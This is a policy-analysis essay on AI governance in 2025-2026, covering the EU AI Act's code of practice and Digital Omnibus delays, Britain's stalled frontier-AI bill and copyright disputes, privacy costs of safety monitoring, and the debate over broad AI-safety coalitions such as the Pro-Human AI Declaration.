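The Act left the details of its rules for general-purpose AI models to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Nearly a thousand participants contributed to the drafting. Separate working groups covered copyright and safety, and the code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

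The copyright chapter asks developers not to get around paywalls, to avoid known piracy sites, to obey the standard file that websites use to keep web crawlers away, and to answer complaints. The more demanding safety chapter requires them to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, send the Commission's AI Office a report before releasing a model, and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. They must also study specific risks, including loss of control, and report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. That deadline might have applied to the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which California decided OpenAI did not have to report.

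OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, which it could do because the chapters were separate, and called the copyright rules an overreach. If xAI had been forced to choose between signing the whole code and signing none of it, it might well have signed none. The separate chapters suited safety advocates better than rights holders, because they let a company endorse the safety commitments while publicly rejecting the copyright ones.

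Rights holders were unhappy with the copyright chapter. That July, about 40 organizations of creators and media companies, including many that had supported the Act, said the code, the template and the Commission's guidelines together failed to deliver what the Act had promised them.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to loosen parts of the Act. The package took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. Those rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to systems built into other products from August 2, 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*).

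The delay hurts privacy groups the most. The conditions on searching recorded footage are part of the high-risk rules, so they will take effect 16 months late, while the ban on live identification is unaffected. The Omnibus also gave companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in their systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). To check whether its hiring software rejects too many members of a minority, a company needs to know which applicants belong to that minority. Groups fighting discrimination have a reason to welcome such checks, but the checks leave companies holding more sensitive data. Privacy groups did gain something from the Omnibus, which added some new prohibited practices.

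Safety advocates and rights holders fared better. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus deal kept August 2, 2026, as the date the AI Office could begin enforcing them, according to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions. The deal also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

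It is too early to judge the Act's results. By December 2026, the AI Office had been able to impose fines for only four months, and a developer can technically satisfy the Act by publishing a vague summary or a thin safety report until someone challenges it.

### Britain's short bill

Peter Kyle, who became Britain's technology secretary in July 2024, had promised to put the voluntary rules for frontier AI "on a statutory footing" and make companies release their safety data, as quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. That month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, mentioned binding requirements for the most powerful models but did not name an AI bill, as Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* pointed out at the time. Ministers had in mind a short bill that would have required companies to submit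 their models for testing by what is now the AI Security Institute.

In December 2024 the government opened a separate consultation on copyright. It preferred to let AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, roughly as in the EU. Musicians, writers and publishers objected that opting out was impractical and that the plan would let AI companies use their work to compete with them.

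Before the consultation closed, rights holders were already fighting over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which mainly concerned data sharing and had nothing on AI training. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords who had long campaigned for children's safety online, proposed an amendment requiring AI companies to disclose the copyrighted works they used. The Lords repeatedly backed versions of it, once by 289 votes to 118, and the House of Commons removed it each time. In June 2025 the Lords gave in, and the bill became law without the disclosure duty.

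The government had to promise a report on copyright and AI within nine months, a compromise that Fairhurst (2026) describes in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on March 18, the legal deadline. It drew on 11,520 consultation responses, most of which reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries. The government said an exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred option, but it proposed no new law on disclosure.

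British rights holders had therefore stopped a change they feared but had not won the one they wanted. The promised follow-up was also slow. In *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of October 13, Caroline Dinenage, the chair of the Commons culture committee, asked which minister was now responsible for the subject and what had happened to a consultation on digital replicas that the government had scheduled for the summer.

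### Did copyright displace safety?

The best evidence that it did comes from June 2025, as the fight in the Lords was ending. The Guardian reported that Kyle now planned a "comprehensive" bill covering both AI safety and copyright, which would not be ready before the next King's Speech. A bill that had needed agreement only on testing a few companies' models now also needed agreement between the creative and technology industries. Nine months later, the government's report found no such agreement.

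Any AI bill would also have given the Lords another chance to add the disclosure duty, and the government had good reason to avoid that because it had just lost several votes on the question. The next delay fits this explanation too. PYMNTS, relaying a Financial Times story, linked the failure of the copyright consultation to officials' belief that the King's Speech of May 2026 would not include an AI bill. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) reported that the speech did not include one.

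But the safety bill was delayed before the copyright dispute peaked. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had put it off because they wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Kidron's clashes with the Commons came three months later. If copyright had been the main obstacle, the government would probably also have returned to a short safety bill after it dropped its opt-out plan in March 2026.

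Ministers gave new reasons for not introducing a bill. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that copyright already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) asked lawyers about this in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, and one said Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer can train on material it owns or licenses. A developer that copies without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the state is unlikely to prosecute it.

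Copyright would be a poor substitute for a safety law even if Narayan were right. The photo agency Getty Images had to drop its claim that Stability AI broke British copyright law by training on Getty's pictures, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Most of the models that worry safety advocates come from American and Chinese companies. A model can be just as dangerous to people in Britain if it was trained abroad, or if its developer paid for every book used to train it.

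On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law for a different reason, that Britain might lose access to the newest models. He also thought that a legal duty to test models before release would be counterproductive and that no country could pass such a law alone. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, adds that officials feared the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. This concern is reasonable, since the institute depends on companies' goodwill. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still sell their models in the EU, where the law requires testing of the most capable ones. The British government has less leverage because its market is much smaller, but it could have asked for duties that these companies already meet elsewhere.

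Copyright therefore probably prolonged a delay that had started for other reasons. It gave ministers a reason to wait in 2025 and an excuse in October 2026, but by December Reynolds could reject the safety law without relying on it.

Parliament was meanwhile moving the other way. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten gaps in Britain's rules, including no legal power to examine models, no duty to report incidents and no power to stop a release. The government had already tried to fill one of these gaps without touching copyright. In October it proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). This is further evidence that ministers could separate AI regulation from copyright when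 they wanted to.

### When safety rules require watching people

Privacy groups and safety advocates rarely had to oppose each other over the AI Act, because Articles 53 and 55 put duties on developers without requiring them to identify their customers. Other safety proposals do require customer identification. California's SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to collect the identity, payment details and business purpose of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and to log the internet addresses the customer used. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

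Rules like these can threaten privacy very little if the threshold is high. A modern AI chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so a single one would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds

to reach SB 1047's threshold, or nearly 8,000 years. Students and hobbyists don't rent computing on that scale. The Commerce Department's proposal was more intrusive because it would have checked foreign customers whatever they bought.

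The conflict is harder to avoid once a model is on sale. Safety advocates worry that someone will use it to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and one way to catch that person is to scan everyone's conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its filter catches 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 99 planners and about 100,000 innocent people. Someone then has to read the flagged conversations, and the company has to store them until that happens.

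Police can also obtain stored conversations, a concern the ACLU raised about email in 1986. Age checks raise similar privacy objections in Britain and the United States. In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan took pride in having announced a social media ban for children under 16, which would be hard to enforce without age checks.

A company can reduce the intrusion by having software review conversations first, quickly deleting those that aren't flagged, and demanding a warrant before it gives anything to the police. Safety advocates can also ask for protections that don't depend on knowing who the user is, such as testing models before release or training them to refuse dangerous requests.

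Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave less room for compromise. A person who runs one on her own computer has more privacy than any online service can offer, because nobody else sees what she types. But that also means nobody can see whether she is planning an attack, and the developer cannot withdraw the model once she has downloaded it, even if it turns out to be dangerous. The Commons committee listed weak safeguards for these irreversible releases among its ten gaps. It also called for a framework of digital rights, so British lawmakers who followed its advice would have to decide how much of this privacy to keep.

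## The argument over whether AI safety advocates should seek broad alliances

Safety advocates have argued for years over whether to campaign with groups whose main worry isn't catastrophe, such as Britain's rights holders. Supporters think AI companies can ignore one group more easily than a coalition. Opponents expect to end up campaigning for laws that other groups want. In 2026 one safety organization tried the idea on a large scale by getting unions, churches and conservative broadcasters to back the same list of principles.

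### Do different harms need the same remedy?

Gideon Futerman, who came to AI from the debate over solar geoengineering, argued for alliances in 2023. At the time, people who worried about present harms, such as biased software, were quarreling with people who worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Futerman thought the quarrel mattered little politically, because both kinds of harm came from a few companies taking risks without oversight. People who consider chatbots stupid and people who consider them nearly superintelligent can both want slower development, legal liability for harmful outputs and tougher competition law.

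Futerman wanted a political alliance rather than a merger, so each side could keep its own research. As a precedent, Futerman cited geoengineering, saying that much smaller and poorer coalitions had delayed the technology for at least a decade.

But harms with the same source can need different remedies. The audits in SB 1047 would not have helped an actor whose voice a studio had copied, and a law requiring the actor's consent does not make a frontier model safer. Copyright lawsuits, which Futerman also counted among the shared tools, make training more expensive, but a developer that can afford the licenses will keep training.

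One reader objected that the size of the harm matters too, because if AI's harms are modest, its benefits may outweigh them and there would be no reason to stop it. Futerman replied that the argument was meant for people who already thought the risks were too high. That is fair, but those people could still stop working together if a company offered to fix only one group's problem.

### Defeating opponents one at a time

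*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models the case for unity mathematically. A movement that wants to stop AI from replacing people fights a side that wants no such limits. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts. The parts fight a series of battles, and a part's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. Each battle moves the front line one step, and a side loses the war when the front has passed through all its parts.

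If the movement has *m* parts, its opponents have *n* parts, and the opponents are *s* times as strong in total, the movement's chance of winning the war is

q = (1 − xᵐ) / (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ), where x = sm/n

(If x is exactly 1, the chance is m/(m + n).)

Suppose the AI companies act as a single bloc and are twice as strong as all their opponents together. If the opponents unite, one battle decides the war, and they have a 33 percent chance of winning it. If they split into performers and safety advocates, each group has a strength of 0.5 against the companies' 2, so it has a 20 percent chance of winning a battle. The companies attack the performers first. If the performers lose, the safety advocates have a 20 percent chance of pushing the front back to where it started. Overall, the divided opponents win the war 24 percent of the time.

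| Parts in the movement | Chance of winning if the companies are twice as strong | Chance of winning if the companies are a quarter as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 80% |
| 2 | 24% | 86% |
| 3 | 17% | 85% |

The members then decide whether to unite. Uniting lowers each member's payoff by *c* now. If the movement wins, each member gets a benefit *b* in every later period. Discounted at rate *r*, these benefits are worth B = b/(eʳ − 1) today.

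| | Movement wins | Movement loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay separate | B | 0 |
| Unite | B − c | −c |

A member gains from uniting if the improvement in the odds, multiplied by B, the value it places on victory, is more than c. In the first column of the example, going from two parts to one improves the odds by 9.5 percentage points. Performers who value victory at 100 would gain 9.5 from uniting, so they would agree to it if c were 5. A group that expects AI not to affect its members for years might value victory at only 40. It would gain 3.8 and refuse to unite. In the model any member can veto a union, so the two groups stay apart and the companies fight them one at a time. Park and Tegmark conclude that the first victims, such as illustrators, need other people to realize that they will be the next victims.

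The last column of the first table shows that the case for a broad alliance depends heavily on the companies being strong. Against a weak opponent, a movement does better split in two, because the opponent then has to beat both parts. Park and Tegmark assume a strong opponent, which seems reasonable given how much money the AI industry has.

The model's other assumptions are harder to defend. In the model, uniting leaves the movement's total strength unchanged, but a teachers' union that appears beside Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, may lose some of its own supporters. Victory is also all or nothing and benefits every member who wants it, but the eastern coal producers and the Sierra Club both wanted scrubbers and still ended up on opposite sides in court. The model leaves out bargaining over terms, as well as anyone who could pay one partner to leave, like the landlords in the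 smoke-alarm example. It helps explain why groups unite, but not which of them will get the law it wanted.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He thought it would be unable to change its demands. People join a movement for a few simple demands and may see any revision as a betrayal, while the rules that would make AI safer keep changing with the technology. A movement formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, would have had an unworkable demand two years later.

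Leicht compared this with road safety, where campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. AI safety advocates have no such way to tell whether the risk of a catastrophe is falling.

He also expected the movement to drift from its original goals. Arguments about losing control of AI have never drawn large protests, so organizers would have to recruit people who fear for their jobs, dislike technology companies or object to a data center. Those people would soon set the movement's direction, and politicians could satisfy them with laws that did little about catastrophic risk.

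His third objection was about credibility. He thought the Senate killed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 because senators believed the public anger was real. If safety donors organized the next wave of phone calls, opponents could dismiss all of them as paid for, including calls that people would have made anyway. Experts who negotiate the details of bills would also get the blame for whatever protesters did.

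Leicht accepted some alliances. He wanted narrow organizations that each speak for one group on one issue, such as artists on copyright or workers on automation. His model was Encode, which combined youth advocacy with support for laws against AI-generated child abuse images. Such groups can support a safety bill when it suits them, and nobody expects them to speak for the whole field.

But one of his own objections applies to them. If safety donors fund an artists' group, opponents can call that group manufactured too. The charge might do more damage if the group had never publicized its interest in safety.

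### Experts without voters

The best reply to Leicht is that expertise gives legislators little reason to listen. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that Congress would act on AI one way or another, and that organized constituencies would shape what it did. If the safety movement stayed out of politics, its concerns would be left out. Leicht worries that popular causes will push catastrophic risk out of the bills. But a 2025 poll cited in the same article found that existential risk already ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, so it may not get into many bills without help.

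Safety advocates have not drawn large crowds on their own. In March 2026, a San Francisco protest against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Leicht conceded to Transformer that the inside approach has drawbacks, because insiders and everyone else now understand AI very differently, and said he had no solution.

His warning about credibility gained some support the following month, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on a public chat server run by the protest group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. But the suspect had written about existential risk, not jobs or data centers, so a safety movement that avoided alliances with unions and parents would still have had this problem.

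Even some supporters of a wider movement doubt that the groups in it could agree on a purpose. Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements, pointed out in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate groups with very different tactics all want less warming. She was not sure that people worried about copyright, jobs, privacy and extinction could find a goal they shared in the same way.

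### How the Pro-Human AI Declaration came about

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a safety organization that Max Tegmark chairs, sought a broad alliance by bringing conservatives, progressives, union officials and church leaders together in a series of workshops. The group met in New Orleans from January 26 to 28, 2026, to ratify a text, which FLI released on March 4.

The first supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) included the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, Parents RISE!, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen, according to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. In all, 908 people and 313 organizations have signed the declaration, including Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs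 Microsoft's AI division.

Signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) did not commit anyone to much. According to the institute's version, signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, and only the institute signed the preamble.

The text has 33 principles, although Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported 34. This table sorts the principles by the partner whose aims each serves most directly, though several could go in more than one row.

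| Partner | Principles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates | Human control (two principles), no race to superintelligence, off-switches, no reckless designs, independent oversight, independent safety standards, no lock-in of society's future | 8 |
| Child-safety, family and faith groups | Child protection, children's right to grow, testing chatbots for harm to mental health, no addictive design, defense of family and community | 5 |
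| Privacy and civil liberties groups | Data rights, psychological privacy, liberty | 3 |
| Unions | Shared prosperity, democratic authority over changes to work and society | 2 |
| Consumer and antimonopoly groups | No monopolies, no bailouts or exemptions, no undue influence over rules, no liability shield, developer liability, honest claims about capabilities, labels on AI content, no AI posing as human, loyalty to clients and patients | 9 |
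| Rights holders and performers | None | 0 |
| Several partners equally | No legal personhood for AI, criminal penalties for executives, explanations of failures, trustworthiness, genuine value, no enfeeblement of users | 6 |

The safety principles are also among the most specific. One would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The prosperity principle, that AI's benefits "should be shared broadly", leaves nearly all the details to legislators.

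The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the country's largest labor federation, issued its own statement the same day. The institute supported the spirit of the principles and added eight policies missing from them, including wider collective bargaining and stronger copyright protection.

FLI also released a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 80 percent preferred humans in charge with strong oversight and 10 percent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* presents this as a clear public mandate. But few people would reject human control when the question mentions no downside to it. The poll is better evidence that these principles are popular than that voters would choose a candidate because of them.

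### What the signatories have done since

Two letters to Congress show which causes reunited some of them. In spring 2026, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and three other organizations led a campaign for federal AI laws that put workers first. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the teachers' federation and Public Citizen among the signers, along with the safety groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. FLI signed only after Congress had received the letter.

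In June, more than 130 groups opposed the Great American AI Act in a letter organized by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. The signers listed in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* include the teachers' federation, Public Citizen and Parents RISE!, but not FLI, the AFL-CIO or SAG-AFTRA. The letter defended laws that mattered to several partners, including SB 53, Tennessee's law on imitated voices and California's law on replicas of dead performers. It also raised a concern of the safety advocates, arguing that states could not stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon if they had no say in how companies trained it.

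The signatories could agree to defend state laws and protect workers, but neither letter asked for the prohibition on superintelligence, the demand that set FLI apart. This is roughly the drift Leicht predicted, though safety advocates still benefited somewhat, since the state laws they were defending included their own.

The declaration's supporters also disagreed about preemption. SAG-AFTRA endorsed the principles in the same month that it endorsed the White House plan to replace many state AI laws. None of the 33 principles clearly forbids such a plan. The declaration opposes exempting AI companies from oversight, but a union can believe that federal oversight is enough.

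The message changed again as it reached the public. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition that the campaign group wrote at the organizers' request, opens with Elon Musk and Sam Altman racing to conquer AI, then turns to energy bills, healthcare costs and the greed of the rich. It also says that AI should not "wipe us out", but a reader could easily sign it as a protest against billionaires.

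### A coalition with a staff

On September 15, 2026, more than 50 organizations started a permanent body called the Pro-Human AI Coalition, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Its founders include its chief executive, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre of FLI, and Frank McCourt, who founded Project Liberty. Project Liberty had supported the declaration.

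The coalition's steering committee consists of FLI, Project Liberty, the Omidyar philanthropic organization, the AI research institute Mila and a group called Ergo Impact. No union, parents' group or church has a seat. The coalition works in five areas, including coordinating policy, testing campaign messages and designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". None of the five is tied to a particular bill, so it is too early to say whose aims the coalition will serve. But committee members will presumably have a large say in which bills the coalition takes up, and the unions that supported the declaration will have to persuade them without a seat on the committee.

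### Marching together under separate names

Some activists have tried to bring more people to protests by allying with other groups without sharing a program. PauseAI's British branch planned a joint protest with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with present harms. Its organizer believed this was the first protest by a coalition of AI activist groups. Each group kept its own name and demands. PauseAI had its own sign-up page and asked for slower frontier development, while Pull the Plug wanted the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions.

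One critic of the plan thought talking about present harms would distract people from the main danger. The measures that would help, such as an international pause, are so drastic that politicians will consider them only if they understand what superintelligence could do. Keeping the demands separate partly answers this objection, because PauseAI's speakers can still explain superintelligence. But a minister who sees the crowd can't tell how many people came because of superintelligence, and may respond to the demand that is easier to meet.

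Other campaigns recruit people with different worries but ask them all to support a single measure. PauseAI's American branch welcomes anyone who accepts its proposed solutions, whatever their reasons. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge promoted by popular video creators, mentions scams, deepfakes and artists who compete with copies of themselves. The statement people sign calls only for a global slowdown through international agreements, and the Center for AI Safety delivers the signatures to lawmakers. Asking for a single measure guards against drift better than a list of 33 principles does, but an artist who signs gets no promise of help with the copies.

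### Who is the less organized partner?

Safety advocates have a lot of money for a movement with few members. FLI has more than 35 full-time employees and planned to spend up to $8 million on one advertising campaign in 2026. In 2021 it received a gift of cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. By paying for nearly everyone else, a few rich donors have got around Olson's free-rider problem, which should make it hard to raise money for a cause that benefits everyone.

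The AFL-CIO's affiliates represent about 15 million workers, and union members pay dues whether or not AI is in the news. Unions also have contracts to enforce and local offices that will remain after a law passes. Their lobbyists deal with Congress on many other subjects, so a legislator who disappoints them on AI has to face them again on wages or pensions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), by comparison, has a staff spread across the United States and Europe that includes researchers as well as lobbyists.

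Child-safety groups vary more in size. Common Sense Media is a large national organization, but several signers of the June letter are small foundations, such as the Alexander Neville Foundation, that parents started after a child died. These parents have little money but great moral authority. In April, The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026) asked Democratic members of Congress to disavow endorsements from Leading the Future, the AI industry's main political fund. AI safety groups joined the appeal, but the release opened with the danger to children and teenagers.

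Other partners can raise money too. Ten foundations committed $500 million over five years to work on AI in fields including labor, the arts and education, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. But the foundations are dividing the money among many causes, and little of it is likely to go to election campaigns. The Guardrails Alliance, a political fund supported by technology workers, unions and parents, had about $5 million in June, while Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, put Leading the Future's resources at more than $100 million. By October, Guardrails Action, one of the groups that signed the June letter, was relying on mobilization, threatening candidates who would not commit to safety regulations with "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

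Which partner has more influence depends on the task. When legislators write rules for frontier AI, safety advocates are usually the organized partner, because they have the money and know the text best. When legislators think about the next election, unions and parents matter more. Influence also depends on who does the organizing. FLI convened the meeting in New Orleans, where eight principles addressed its concerns and two addressed the unions'. A few months later, FLI signed a letter from labor groups to Congress that was about workers and did not mention loss of control.
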